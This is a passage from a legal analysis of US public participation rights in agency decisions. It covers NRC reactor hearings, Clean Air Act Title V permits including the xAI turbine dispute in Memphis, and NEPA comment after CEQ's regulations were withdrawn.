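Judges have been interpreting the word "hearing" in other statutes for decades, usually because a party wanted a trial and the agency offered less. In the leading case, the Interstate Commerce Commission raised the charges that railroads paid for keeping each other's freight cars, in order to relieve a shortage of cars. The statute allowed it to set such charges "after hearing". The Commission accepted evidence only in writing, and two railroads sued.

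In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), the Supreme Court sided with the Interstate Commerce Commission, holding that the words "after hearing" did not trigger the APA's formal procedures. Justice Rehnquist wrote that the term "hearing" "undoubtedly has a host of meanings". For a charge that applied across an industry, a chance to submit written evidence and argument was enough. But his reasoning concerned rulemaking, which he contrasted with disputes about facts particular to one party, so he left open what the word means when an agency decides on a license.

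Appeals courts gave conflicting answers. In *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978), the utility behind the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire wanted to discharge heated water into the sea. The Clean Water Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issue the permit "after opportunity for public hearing". The agency held a hearing, but its head consulted an internal panel of scientists before approving the discharge. The federal appeals court in Boston reasoned that a permit decision depends on specific facts about one applicant, and that trial-type procedures are good at testing such facts. It presumed that Congress wants a hearing on a permit to be on the record unless the statute indicates otherwise. The panel had supplied information that was not in the record and the plant's opponents could not answer, so the court sent the case back to the agency.

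Five years later, the appeals court in Chicago started from the opposite presumption. The NRC had allowed the owner of a closed thorium plant in West Chicago, Illinois, to demolish buildings and store contaminated material on the site. The city demanded a formal hearing under section 189 but got only a chance to object in writing. In *City of West Chicago v. NRC* (1983), the court held that Congress must make clear that it wants formal procedures, though it need not use the exact words "on the record". Section 189 did not make that clear for a license to handle nuclear materials, so the written exchange was enough. The case did not settle what the section requires for a reactor.

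In 1984, the Supreme Court told judges in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that the agency administers. The word "hearing" is highly ambiguous, and agencies began to win cases over its meaning almost automatically.

The appeals court in Washington had earlier suggested that it shared the Boston court's presumption, but abandoned it in *Chemical Waste Management v. EPA* (1989). Companies had objected to informal hearings on certain orders to investigate and clean up hazardous waste. The statute required a "public hearing", and the court ruled that the agency could choose the procedure. The Boston court followed in *Dominion Energy Brayton Point v. Johnson* (2006). The owner of a Massachusetts power station sought a formal hearing on its own discharge permit, under the same clause of the Clean Water Act as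 in *Seacoast*. After *Seacoast*, EPA had adopted a rule providing for informal hearings. The court deferred to the agency because it had not found the clause unambiguous in *Seacoast*.

In both cases, a regulated company rather than an environmental group wanted the trial. A company with a lot of money at stake values the power to cross-examine government experts and can afford to use it.

The same Boston court considered reactor hearings in *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States* (2004). Antinuclear groups challenged the NRC's 2004 rule, which replaced traditional discovery with automatic disclosure of documents in most cases and had the hearing judges ask most of the questions. The groups argued that section 189 requires a formal hearing. The court did not decide that question because it found that the new procedures met the APA's standards for formal hearings anyway. The APA does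 not guarantee discovery, and the NRC assured the court that its rules would allow as much cross-examination as the APA requires. The court warned that it might rule differently if the agency did not keep that assurance.

### What is left of these decisions after *Loper Bright*

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may learn from an agency's interpretation but do not have to accept it, even when the text is ambiguous.

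*Chemical Waste* and *Dominion* both rested on *Chevron*, but the overruling of *Chevron* does not undo them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that earlier decisions upholding specific agency actions remain precedents, and that reliance on *Chevron* is not by itself enough reason to overrule one. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati applied this passage in *Tennessee v. Becerra* (2024), treating a 1991 Supreme Court decision on family-planning grants as still binding even though it had deferred to the agency. *Tennessee* helps EPA but is not conclusive, because lower courts must follow the Supreme Court anyway, and *Dominion* is only an appeals court's decision.

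*Dominion* is the weaker of the two. The Boston court set *Seacoast* aside without concluding that it had misread the Clean Water Act. The court relied instead on the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *Brand X*, which said that an agency could displace a court's reading of an ambiguous statute. That rule grew out of *Chevron* and now has little legal support. A litigant could therefore ask a court elsewhere to adopt *Seacoast*'s reading as the better one. The agency would cite *Florida East Coast* and *City of West Chicago*, which predate *Chevron* and don't depend on it. EPA's existing procedures are probably safe in Boston and Washington, but a new agency would have less protection if it offered only an informal hearing under a statute that didn't explain what "hearing" meant.

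The NRC's new mandatory hearing is a new procedure under an old clause. The agency argues that it has broad discretion because Congress left "hearing" undefined. That argument would have been very strong under *Chevron*, but the agency now has to persuade a judge that the word means a public meeting, or that Congress let the agency choose. Under *Loper Bright*, courts give the most respect to interpretations that an agency adopted near the time of the statute and has held ever since. The NRC can't claim that consistency, since it recalled in its March 2026 proposal on contested hearings that its predecessor once believed the Act required formal hearings in every case.

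A challenger could also cite the sentence that follows the mandatory-hearing clause in the U.S. Code. It says that if the Commission has issued a construction permit "following the holding of such a hearing", it may later issue the operating license without a hearing unless someone requests one. Congress seems to have treated the first hearing as a reason for skipping the second, and a comment session held before the staff have reviewed anything is a weak reason. But ordinary usage favors the NRC, because town councils routinely call such a meeting a public hearing, and *Vermont Yankee* forbids judges to add procedures that the statute does not contain. The NRC has a respectable case, but it no longer wins by default if the arguments are evenly balanced.

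### When Congress adds "on the record"

A statute can specify the kind of hearing it guarantees, as Congress did for plants that enrich uranium for reactor fuel. The NRC's *Uranium Enrichment Regulations* explain that a 1990 law moved these plants from the licensing regime for production facilities to the provisions for nuclear materials. The same law gave them their own hearing clause, section 193(b) of the Atomic Energy Act. It requires the Commission to conduct "a single adjudicatory hearing on the record" on a plant's construction and operation, and to complete the hearing and issue a decision before granting the license.

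This wording settles most of what section 189 leaves open. "On the record" requires the APA's formal procedures, so the NRC must base its decision on the hearing record and issue findings. Under the timing rule, a meeting in the first month would not be enough if the actual decision were made elsewhere. The June 2026 policy statement therefore does not apply to enrichment plants, as Morgan Lewis points out. In its March proposal, the NRC also named these plants as the one exception to the prevailing view that informal hearings satisfy the Act.

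Even here, the agency has simplified its procedures. The contested-hearing rule of November 2026 moved enrichment licensing from Subpart G of the NRC's regulations to Subpart L, according to Gayed. Subpart G is the NRC's most formal set of procedures and resembles civil litigation, with depositions and lawyers cross-examining each other's witnesses. Subpart L contains the simpler procedures that the Boston court reviewed in 2004.

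The most likely legal basis for the move is *Citizens Awareness Network*. If Subpart L meets the APA's standards for a formal hearing, as the court found in 2004, then a hearing under Subpart L can also be "on the record". The APA's allowance for written evidence in first-time licensing also supports this reading. The argument is sound as long as the boards allow cross-examination where it is necessary. But the court reviewed the 2004 version of the rules. The November 2026 rule made oral hearings optional and narrowed disclosure, so a challenger could argue that the court's approval does not cover the new procedures.

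This question matters in practice because companies are applying again. In March 2026, the NRC received an application from Orano, whose French parent is state-owned, to build an enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Whichever subpart governs the case, the Commission can't license the plant until it has held a hearing and decided on the record, even if nobody objects.

### Can an agency keep an issue out of the hearing?

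An agency that must hold a hearing could still make it worthless by excluding the subject people care about. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., limited agencies' power to do this in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984), the case about emergency exercises.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required each new plant to rehearse an evacuation with local authorities before running at full power. Opponents could at first contest the results in the licensing hearing. But an exercise makes most sense shortly before a plant starts, and a hearing that late could leave a finished reactor idle. So in 1982 the NRC stopped letting opponents contest the results in the hearing, though it still relied on them in its licensing decision.

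The agency defended the rule by arguing that it could define the scope of a hearing because Section 189 does not. It also compared an exercise to the inspections and tests that the APA exempts from formal hearings, and noted that an opponent who learned of a serious failure could ask the agency to reopen the record.

The court rejected all of these arguments. It accepted that the NRC had wide discretion over which facts matter to a license, but held that once the agency had made a fact material, section 189 gave an affected person the right to a hearing on it. An exercise that observers have to evaluate was not the kind of objective test that could replace a hearing. Reopening the record was not a substitute either, because the agency could refuse to do so and required more from a person who asked to reopen than from one who raised an issue on time.

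The decision came a month before *Chevron* and did not depend on deference, so *Loper Bright* leaves it intact. It is the strongest protection that courts have found in the bare word "hearing", but the NRC could end the right to a hearing on exercises by no longer treating them as relevant to a license. The NRC can also argue that the decision does not apply to the mandatory hearing, because it interpreted the hearing that an affected person requests, and the farmer can still request a contested hearing on any material issue.

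The table sets out the main phrases and how courts have read them.

| Wording | Where it appears | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| "after hearing" | Interstate Commerce Act, on charges for freight cars | A chance to submit written evidence and argument, at least for a rule (*Florida East Coast*, 1973) |
| "after opportunity for public hearing" | Clean Water Act, on discharge permits | A hearing on the record (*Seacoast*, 1978); later, an informal hearing if EPA so chose (*Dominion*, 2006) |
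| "public hearing" | Hazardous waste law, on cleanup orders | An informal hearing if EPA so chose (*Chemical Waste*, 1989) |
| "shall grant a hearing upon the request" of an affected person | Atomic Energy Act, section 189(a) | For a materials license, a written exchange (*City of West Chicago*, 1983). For a reactor, a hearing on every material issue that the person properly raises (*Union of Concerned Scientists*, 1984); whether it must be formal is unsettled (*Citizens Awareness Network*, 2004) |
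| "shall hold a hearing" | Atomic Energy Act, section 189(a), on construction permits | Equal treatment of environmental and safety issues (*Calvert Cliffs*, 1971, applying NEPA); in the NRC's view since 2026, a public meeting without findings |
| "a single adjudicatory hearing on the record" | Atomic Energy Act, section 193(b), on enrichment plants | By its terms, the APA's formal procedures and a decision before the license issues |

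## How do Clean Air Act permits give the public a say?

Under the Clean Air Act, people can comment on a large polluter's permit without showing a personal stake or getting a contention admitted, as opponents of a reactor must. State and local agencies issue most of these permits, following minimum standards set by the EPA. The APA binds only federal agencies, so the right to comment on a state or local permit comes from the Clean Air Act, EPA regulations or state law, depending on the kind of permit.

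### Permits to build

Section 165 covers large new sources of pollution in areas where the air meets national standards. For most industries, a source is large if it could emit at least 250 tons of a pollutant a year. A company needs a permit before it builds such a source, and the permit must require the best available pollution controls.

Section 165(a)(2) also requires a public hearing before anyone may build such a plant. Interested persons may appear and submit "written or oral presentations" on the plant's effect on air quality, alternatives to the plant, control technology requirements, and "other appropriate considerations".

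Congress described the hearing in much more detail in the Clean Air Act than in the reactor statute, which leaves "hearing" undefined. People can speak as well as write, but nothing in the wording suggests a right to cross-examine anyone. Comments can address alternatives, so a resident may argue that the company should use a different fuel or build somewhere else, not just that its filters are inadequate. The agency must listen to these arguments but can reject them.

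Smaller projects need a minor construction permit, issued under the state's own plan for meeting air standards. Section 165 does not cover these permits. EPA's regulations require states to take public comment on them for 30 days but do not require a hearing.

### Permits to operate

In 1990 Congress added Title V, sections 501 to 507 of the Act, which requires large sources of air pollution and some smaller ones to hold an operating permit. The permit lasts up to five years and lists in one document all the air pollution requirements that apply to a plant. Title V generally adds no pollution limits of its own, so a commenter can argue that a permit omits a requirement or fails to enforce it, but not that the requirement should be stricter.

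Under section 502(b)(6), in the U.S. Code's *Subchapter V—Permits* (2016), every permit program must have adequate ways of notifying the public, "including offering an opportunity for public comment and a hearing". It must also offer state court review of the final permit to the applicant, "any person who participated in the public comment process", and anyone else whom other law allows to sue.

Under Title V's court-review clause, commenting on a permit is one way to qualify to challenge it in court. In a reactor case, by contrast, Texas lost its challenge because commenting had not made it a party. States can't easily narrow the Title V right. In *Virginia v. Browner* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld EPA's rejection of Virginia's program because the state let commenters sue only if they had a substantial financial interest.

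Congress required EPA to turn section 502(b)(6) into minimum standards for state programs. EPA can withdraw approval of a program that doesn't follow the standards on public participation. A state without an adequate program faces federal sanctions, and EPA must eventually run a program there.

### From application to petition

For example, a glass factory applies for its first Title V permit. A nurse who lives downwind suspects that the factory's furnace emits more smog-forming nitrogen oxides than the law allows.

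Section 503(e) of the Clean Air Act lets anyone read a factory's permit application, compliance plan, and later monitoring reports. The company may submit trade secrets separately to keep them out of the public file, but the contents of the permit cannot be confidential.

The state agency's staff then write a draft permit and a statement of its legal and factual basis. The eCFR's *State Operating Permit Programs* (2026) requires them to announce the draft in a newspaper or on a website, and to notify everyone on a mailing list that anyone can join. The notice must explain where to get the draft and the supporting documents. The public then has at least 30 days to comment. The agency must offer a hearing but doesn't have to hold one. If it does, it must announce the hearing at least 30 days ahead.

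The nurse finds that the draft permit limits the furnace to 40 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour but requires a chimney test only once every five years. She writes that one test in five years cannot show whether the furnace meets an hourly limit, and that the Act requires enough monitoring to assure compliance. She doesn't need a lawyer or an expert to submit this comment.

The agency must keep a public record of the commenters and the issues they raised, and answer every significant comment in writing. It sends the proposed permit and those answers to EPA, which has 45 days to review the permit and must object if it finds that the permit does not comply with the Act. The agency cannot issue the permit if EPA objects.

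If EPA does not object to a permit, anyone may petition it to object within 60 days after the review period ends. The EPA Administrator must decide the petition within another 60 days and may not delegate the decision. The petitioner has the burden of proof, but if she "demonstrates" that the permit does not comply, the Administrator "shall issue an objection". If the Administrator denies the petition, the petitioner can challenge the denial in a federal appeals court.

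The permit can take effect while the petition is pending. If EPA grants the nurse's petition after the state has issued the permit, EPA must modify, terminate or revoke the permit. The state has 90 days to submit a revised permit that meets the objection. If it doesn't, EPA issues or denies the permit itself.

Some of these steps come from the statute and some only from EPA's regulations.

| Step | Time allowed | Source of the duty |
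|---|---|---|
| Public access to the application | None stated | Statute |
| Comment and the offer of a hearing | At least 30 days | Statute; the regulations set the number of days |
| Written answers to significant comments | Before EPA's review period begins | Regulations |
| EPA's review | 45 days | Statute |
| Petition to EPA | 60 days after EPA's review period ends | Statute |
| EPA's decision on the petition | 60 days | Statute |
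| Review in state court | Set by state law | Statute |

EPA could shorten the comment period or drop the duty to answer comments by changing its regulations, but only Congress can abolish the comment opportunity or the petition. The right to an answer is the most valuable of the rights that exist only in regulations, and EPA added it only in 2020. The statute itself requires an answer only when the permitting agency rejects changes recommended by a nearby state, and the agency must then give its reasons in writing.

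### Why the comment has to come first

Under section 505(b)(2), a petition may rely only on objections that someone raised "with reasonable specificity" during the comment period. This rule keeps opponents from saving their best arguments until the permit is in force, gives the agency that wrote the permit the first chance to correct it, and lets EPA decide the petition from an existing record.

People who don't know the law can also lose their chance to petition under this rule. If the nurse had written only that the factory was making her patients ill, she probably could not have petitioned about the chimney tests. She need not have raised the objection herself, though, so she could rely on an environmental group's comment about the same problem. The rule also makes exceptions for objections that were impracticable to raise in time or whose grounds arose later. If the factory's first monitoring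 report revealed an error in the permit a week after comments closed, she could still petition about that error.

An effective comment, like an NRC contention, has to identify a particular defect. A commenter who fails to identify one loses only an afternoon's work, while a reactor opponent may have paid a hydrologist to help prepare a contention. Commenters also can't question the company's engineers, so they have to find the defect in the documents.

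### Changes that avoid comment

The eCFR exempts many changes to factories' permits from public comment. The permitting agency can use an administrative amendment to correct a spelling error, record a new owner or require more frequent monitoring, all without notifying the public.

More substantial changes can qualify as minor modifications, but only if they do not violate any requirement, significantly change the permit's monitoring, need a new emission limit worked out for that particular plant, or require a federal construction permit. The company drafts the new permit terms and certifies that the change meets the criteria. A state may let the company make the change on the day it files.

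The agency notifies EPA and nearby states of the request within five working days, but it doesn't have to notify residents or take comments. It then usually has about 90 days to approve the change, reject it or require the full procedure. In the meantime, if the company breaks the terms it proposed, the state can enforce the old ones. The agency also can't grant the company a permit shield, which protects a company from enforcement as long as it follows its permit.

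Every other change is a significant modification and goes through the same notice, comment and EPA review as a new permit. This includes any significant change to existing monitoring terms and any relaxation of reporting. If the glass factory wanted to test its chimney every five years instead of every year, the nurse could comment. If it added a small piece of equipment that existing rules covered, she might learn of it only afterward. She could presumably still petition EPA, since she had no comment period in which to object.

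The exemption for minor modifications has some support in the statute. Section 502(b)(6) calls for "streamlined" procedures, and section 502(b)(10) allows certain changes without any permit revision if the company gives regulators seven days' notice. But section 502(b)(6) also covers permit "revisions" and contains no exception to public comment for small ones.

An agency may also issue a general permit for many similar pollution sources after the full public procedure, and then let each source join without another comment period. Under EPA's regulations, the decision to let a source join is not a final permit action that a court can review. A resident therefore has to comment on the general permit, possibly before she knows that a plant near her will use it.

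### What EPA changed in 2026

The Title V procedures are in part 70 of EPA's regulations. EPA amended that part several times in 2026 but did not change the provisions on comments and petitions. On June 1, in a rule published on GovInfo, it restored a defense for companies that exceed their limits in an emergency. A July amendment seems to have been EPA's approval of new permit fees in the District of Columbia, which took effect on July 6, according to PRIA's *Clean Air Act Title V Operating Permit Program Revision; District of Columbia*.

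A rule that EPA published on September 25, effective October 26, affects the public more. *Title V and the Public Health Role of Permit Plans* (Johansson, 2026) explains that a construction permit a state has already issued now generally settles the plant's obligations on the matters it covers, so Title V review is not usually a second chance to contest them. If the nurse thinks the state should have required better controls on the furnace, she must object before the company builds it. The rule protects companies from losing a dispute after they have spent money on construction. Congress limited the hearing on a finished reactor for the same reason.

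The September rule makes comments on construction permits more important, but EPA has proposed to stop requiring agencies to take them for smaller projects. *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (EPA, 2026), which the Administrator signed on July 1, would remove the federal minimum for comment on minor construction permits and let each state or local agency decide whether to notify residents and take comments. According to *Minor Air Permits Face Widening Public Backlash* (Jones, 2026), EPA argues that the Act does not require public comment for minor sources.

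Nearly 200 groups asked EPA in August to withdraw the plan, pointing out that data centers often use these permits, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Coalition Urges EPA to Keep Public Participation Requirements for Air Permits* (2026). The plan was still a proposal on November 28. If EPA adopts it, a state could approve a small expansion of an existing factory without public comment, and the September rule would generally keep people from contesting that approval during review of the factory's operating permit. EPA could not exclude the public this way for large new plants, because sections 165(a)(2) and 502(b)(6) protect the public's role in those permits.

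### The turbines in Memphis

A recent dispute over a minor construction permit involved Colossus, an AI data center in southwest Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI began operating in June 2024. To power the site, xAI installed 35 gas turbines without any permit, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The law center, which represented opponents of the project, considers this illegal. xAI and the Shelby County Health Department, which issues local air permits, maintained that temporary turbines did not need permits.

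An xAI affiliate later applied for a county permit for 15 permanent turbines. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an anonymous compilation of documents from the dispute, puts their potential emissions at 87.14 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is below both the 250 tons that would trigger section 165 and the 100 tons at which a source normally counts as major under Title V. The county therefore treated the project as a minor source, and the public had neither of the participation rights that Congress wrote into the Act.

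People could comment because EPA's regulations, and probably Tennessee's, require public comment on minor permits. In notices about other companies' projects, the Tennessee Division of Air Pollution Control cites a state rule requiring public notice and 30 days for comment. Neither set of rules seems to have required a hearing. As local groups campaigned against the turbines, the county's health director, Michelle Taylor, said she would schedule a hearing, according to Dries in *Officials seeks public comment on xAI air permit*. She also warned that an air permit "does not mean a project is healthy", only that the application meets the legal requirements.

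The county received more than 1,000 comments, according to *Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit* (Hardiman, 2025). The Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America (2025), a patients' group, urged the county to deny the permit and objected to the "excessive and previously undisclosed use of gas turbine generators" at the site. On July 2, 2025, the county approved all 15 turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, complained that officials had ignored hundreds of comments opposing the draft permit.

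It is unclear whether the comments changed any condition of the permit. The clearest change came about nine months later, at the company's request. According to the Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026), the affiliate asked to convert its construction permit into an operating permit and reduce the number of turbines from 15 to 12. The county gave the public 30 days to comment in writing and said in the same notice that it intended to approve the request.

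### The appeal and the lawsuit

The NAACP and the local group Young, Gifted & Green appealed the 2025 permit to the county's Air Pollution Control Board, arguing that the county had put the project in the wrong category. According to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, they identified at least 11 turbines still on the site but not covered by the permit, which could emit at least 560 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If those turbines counted, the site would already be a major source, and the new turbines would need the review that section 165 requires, including best available controls and a public hearing.

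The county did not count them because it classified temporary turbines as "nonroad engines", which are exempt from these permits. This classification determined how much say the public had, but commenters had little chance to contest it. According to the compilation, the county first put its reasoning in writing on the day it issued the permit.

The board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one on December 15, 2025, after a seven-hour hearing that hundreds of people attended. xAI had removed the temporary turbines by then, and the board considered the dispute moot, according to the compilation. A lawyer for xAI told the board that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud", according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. The opponents' lawyers said the board had dismissed the appeal "without consideration of the law on the merits". Their criticism was fair, because removing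 the turbines did not settle whether the county had been right to ignore them when it chose the type of permit.

In January 2026, too late for the appeal, EPA issued a new rule on gas turbines. The NAACP took the rule as confirmation that large turbines need permits. As of about May 2026, the compilation recorded no challenge to the Memphis permit in a Tennessee court.

Opponents have had more success in court over a different xAI site, in Southaven, Mississippi. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) reports that the NAACP sued the company on April 14, 2026, for building and running 27 turbines there without air permits. The NAACP sued under a provision of the Act that lets private citizens enforce it. The federal Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed, but Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19.

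Eleven days later she also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her holding that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air plan. She has not decided whether the company broke the law. The suit is about the lack of permits for those 27 turbines, so an NAACP victory would not reopen the Memphis permit.

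Mississippi has separately approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines at Southaven. Nobody spoke in favor of the turbines at a public hearing in February 2026, according to the compilation, and the state's permit board approved them unanimously three weeks later. The state's environmental agency upheld the permits after two days of testimony, according to The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits*.

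None of these air permits gave residents a say over the AI models that xAI trains with the turbines' power. Someone in Memphis could have written to the county about the risks of Grok, the company's chatbot, but the permit covered only emissions, and the county could not have refused it because of what a model might do. The result would probably have been the same under section 165. A resident might cite the phrase "other appropriate considerations", but that phrase ends a list about air quality, alternatives to the plant and pollution controls, and a court would be unlikely to read it to cover the behavior of software.

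## Does environmental review under NEPA guarantee public comment?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), as Congress amended it in 2023, requires a federal agency to invite public comment only once, when it announces that it will prepare a full study of a project. For more than 40 years, regulations let anyone read an agency's draft study of a major project and send comments that the agency had to answer, but the government withdrew those regulations in 2025. Congress amended NEPA again on December 3, 2026, mainly to speed up approvals.

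### How NEPA attaches to a license

NEPA adds a study to decisions that federal agencies make under other laws, and does not create any licenses itself. An agency may have to finish the study before it can issue a permit, but the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains that finishing it neither grants nor denies approval.

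The duty under NEPA covers "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". A private project can involve a federal action when it needs a federal agency's permission. Under the 2023 amendments, the agency must have substantial control over the action and responsibility for it, and decisions that leave the agency no discretion don't count. Clean Air Act permits fall outside NEPA because states issue most of them and Congress in 1974 exempted every EPA action under that Act.

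Suppose a company wants to dig a copper mine on federal land, and a rancher nearby waters her cattle from a spring that the mine might drain. The Department of the Interior, which manages the land, must choose one of three levels of review:

- A **categorical exclusion** covers a type of action that normally has no significant environmental effect. The agency prepares no study.
- An **environmental assessment** is a shorter study, for actions whose effects are unknown or unlikely to be significant. If it finds no significant effect, the review ends there.
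- An **environmental impact statement** (EIS) is the full study, for actions with reasonably foreseeable significant effects.

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House body that advises on NEPA, estimated in the early 2010s that about 95% of reviews were categorical exclusions and fewer than 1% were environmental impact statements (EISs). A right to comment on an EIS therefore applies to very few federal decisions, though they include many of the largest projects.

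An agency can't use a categorical exclusion in "extraordinary circumstances". The Department of the Interior's list of these circumstances included highly controversial environmental effects until the department deleted that item in 2025. Its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that people often misread the item as covering any controversy about a project, and that a separate item already covers highly uncertain effects. An opponent who wants to block an exclusion must now rely on uncertainty about the effects or on another item on the list.

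### What the statute requires

Section 102(2)(C) requires an agency preparing an environmental impact statement to obtain comments from other federal agencies with relevant legal authority or expertise. It doesn't mention public comments. The agency must make the statement available to the public, along with the views of federal, state and local environmental agencies, but only as the Freedom of Information Act provides.

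Exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act can keep an environmental impact statement (EIS) from the public entirely. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), opponents of a Navy weapons depot demanded an EIS on the storage of nuclear weapons there. The Supreme Court held that the Navy didn't have to release one, because the Act exempts classified information. If the Navy did plan to store nuclear weapons there, it might have to write an EIS only for its own use. The Act also exempts trade secrets.

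Congress added NEPA's only public comment requirement in 2023. Section 107(c) requires the notice announcing an environmental impact statement to request public comment on alternatives, effects, and relevant information or studies. It does not require the agency to respond to the comments, and it does not require a similar request for an environmental assessment.

At this stage the rancher can tell officials about a spring that isn't on their maps, or propose a different site for the waste rock. But she has to comment before there is any analysis to check, as do people at the NRC's new public meetings on reactors.

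### Where comment on the draft came from

CEQ's 1978 regulations filled this gap. An agency had to publish a draft EIS, seek comments from people who might be interested or affected, and allow at least 45 days for them. It then had to answer the comments in the final statement and usually wait another 30 days before deciding. The rancher could have asked a hydrologist to review the draft and obtained a written answer from the agency to the hydrologist's criticisms.

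The regulations bound every federal agency, but their legal basis was weak. NEPA did not expressly authorize CEQ to issue them. President Carter had ordered CEQ to do so, and the agencies to comply, in Executive Order 11991 in 1977. In 1989 CEQ's chairman, Alan Hill, warned a Senate subcommittee that the rules rested solely on an executive order and were "always subject to challenge". He asked for statutory authority, but Congress did not provide it.

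In November 2024, two of the three judges on a federal appeals court panel in Washington concluded in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* that CEQ never had the power to issue binding rules. Most of that court's judges later said the panel had not needed to decide the point. President Trump made the dispute largely irrelevant on January 20, 2025, when he revoked Carter's order and told CEQ to propose rescinding the regulations.

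On February 25, 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) published an interim rule removing its NEPA regulations, effective April 11. It accepted comments for 30 days before the rule took effect, although it maintained that the law did not require it to. According to CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), it received about 108,385 submissions, of which some 90,000 were form letters and about 457 were unique. None changed CEQ's conclusion, and it finalized the rule without amendment on January 8, 2026.

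CEQ argued that NEPA gives it advisory tasks: consulting, reviewing and recommending. In 1984 Congress expressly authorized CEQ to make rules for running a small fund, so Congress knew how to give it rulemaking power. Opponents replied that Congress had ratified the regulations by copying parts of them into NEPA in 2023 and by citing them in many other laws, including a 2015 transportation act. CEQ answered that Congress passed those laws while Carter's order was in force and had merely accepted the situation the order created.

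CEQ has the better argument about the text, but that argument explains only why CEQ could no longer bind other agencies. Each agency still had to adopt its own NEPA procedures and could have used them to keep public comment on drafts.

### What the agencies did next

Many agencies issued new procedures within days of June 30, 2025. Several, including the Departments of Energy and Defense, moved most of theirs out of the Code of Federal Regulations and into separate documents. The table shows where selected agencies stood afterward.

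| Agency | Where its NEPA procedures are | Public comment on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Department of the Interior | Mostly in a handbook | Optional; it must request comment only in the notice of an EIS |
| Department of Energy | Mostly in a separate document | Optional, with the same required request |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines and private dams | Still in its regulations, minus the references to CEQ's rules | Its regulations still provide for draft statements |
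| Federal Highway Administration | Still in its regulations | Highway law sets a comment period of up to 60 days on draft statements |
| Army Corps of Engineers, for permits to fill wetlands | New regulations | The Clean Water Act separately requires notice and an opportunity for a public hearing on the permit |

The rights in the last two rows are the most secure because they come from other statutes. For example, the loss of CEQ's 1978 rules did not remove a highway opponent's chance to comment on a draft.

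At Interior, by contrast, an official chooses whether the rancher gets a chance to comment. The department finalized its new NEPA procedures on February 24, 2026. Its regulations still include provisions on emergencies, categorical exclusions and studies written by applicants or contractors, which it describes as tools to "expedite NEPA reviews". After comments on the interim version, it restored rules on how state, local and tribal agencies with special expertise take part in a review. Most of the other procedures are now in the handbook.

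Moving NEPA procedures from regulations to a handbook makes them easier for the Interior Department to change. Interior says it wants to change policy faster than it could with regulations. It also kept its procedures in a manual before 2008, but CEQ's rules then required it to seek public comment before revising them. That requirement no longer exists. Commitments in a handbook are also harder to enforce than those in a regulation, because courts often treat manuals as internal guidance.

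More broadly, the government argues that reviews had become far too long. The new procedures incorporate the limits Congress set in 2023, normally two years and 150 pages for an EIS, and a second round of comments takes up part of the two years. Supporters of CEQ's rule also argued that agencies know their own programs best and that a one-size-fits-all process had hurt them. Opponents told CEQ that its rules had protected the environment since 1978 through a coordinated federal approach, and that removing them would cause uncertainty.

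Comment on a draft does take time, as the government says, because officials must wait for the comments and then answer them. But a deadline can accommodate a 45-day comment period, and the draft is the first document in which an outsider can check the agency's work. For people like the rancher, the main benefit of Interior's old procedures was the chance to be heard before the decision. Interior overlooks them when it argues that, since NEPA dictates no particular outcome, nobody has a legitimate interest in relying on those procedures.

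An opponent of the new procedures would probably do best to challenge a particular project for which the agency skipped the draft EIS. The opponent could cite *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), in which the Supreme Court described an EIS, in draft and final form, as a springboard for public comment. But the Court was describing a system that included CEQ's regulations. Under *Vermont Yankee*, judges may not add a step that the statute doesn't require, so the opponent would still have to show that NEPA's text requires that step.

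### The railroad in Utah

The Supreme Court made NEPA suits harder to win in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. Before approving it, the Board published a draft EIS, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and produced a final statement of about 3,600 pages. An appeals court found the statement inadequate because it contained too little about the extra drilling the railroad would encourage and about the refining of the oil in other states.

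All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that courts must give agencies substantial deference on what to study and in how much detail. An agency need not analyze the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place from the one before it. A deficient statement doesn't automatically justify canceling the approval, unless there is reason to think a better one might have led the agency to refuse. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to reject the railroad over what others would do with the oil.

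The Council on Environmental Quality cites the decision as support for its reforms, since Kavanaugh complained that fear of lawsuits was producing "ever longer" statements. But the Court did not consider whether agencies must publish drafts. The decision affects commenters indirectly, because agencies take a well-argued comment more seriously if ignoring it might lose them a lawsuit. The decision lowers that risk, especially for comments about what happens upstream or downstream of a project.

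### The permitting law of December 2026

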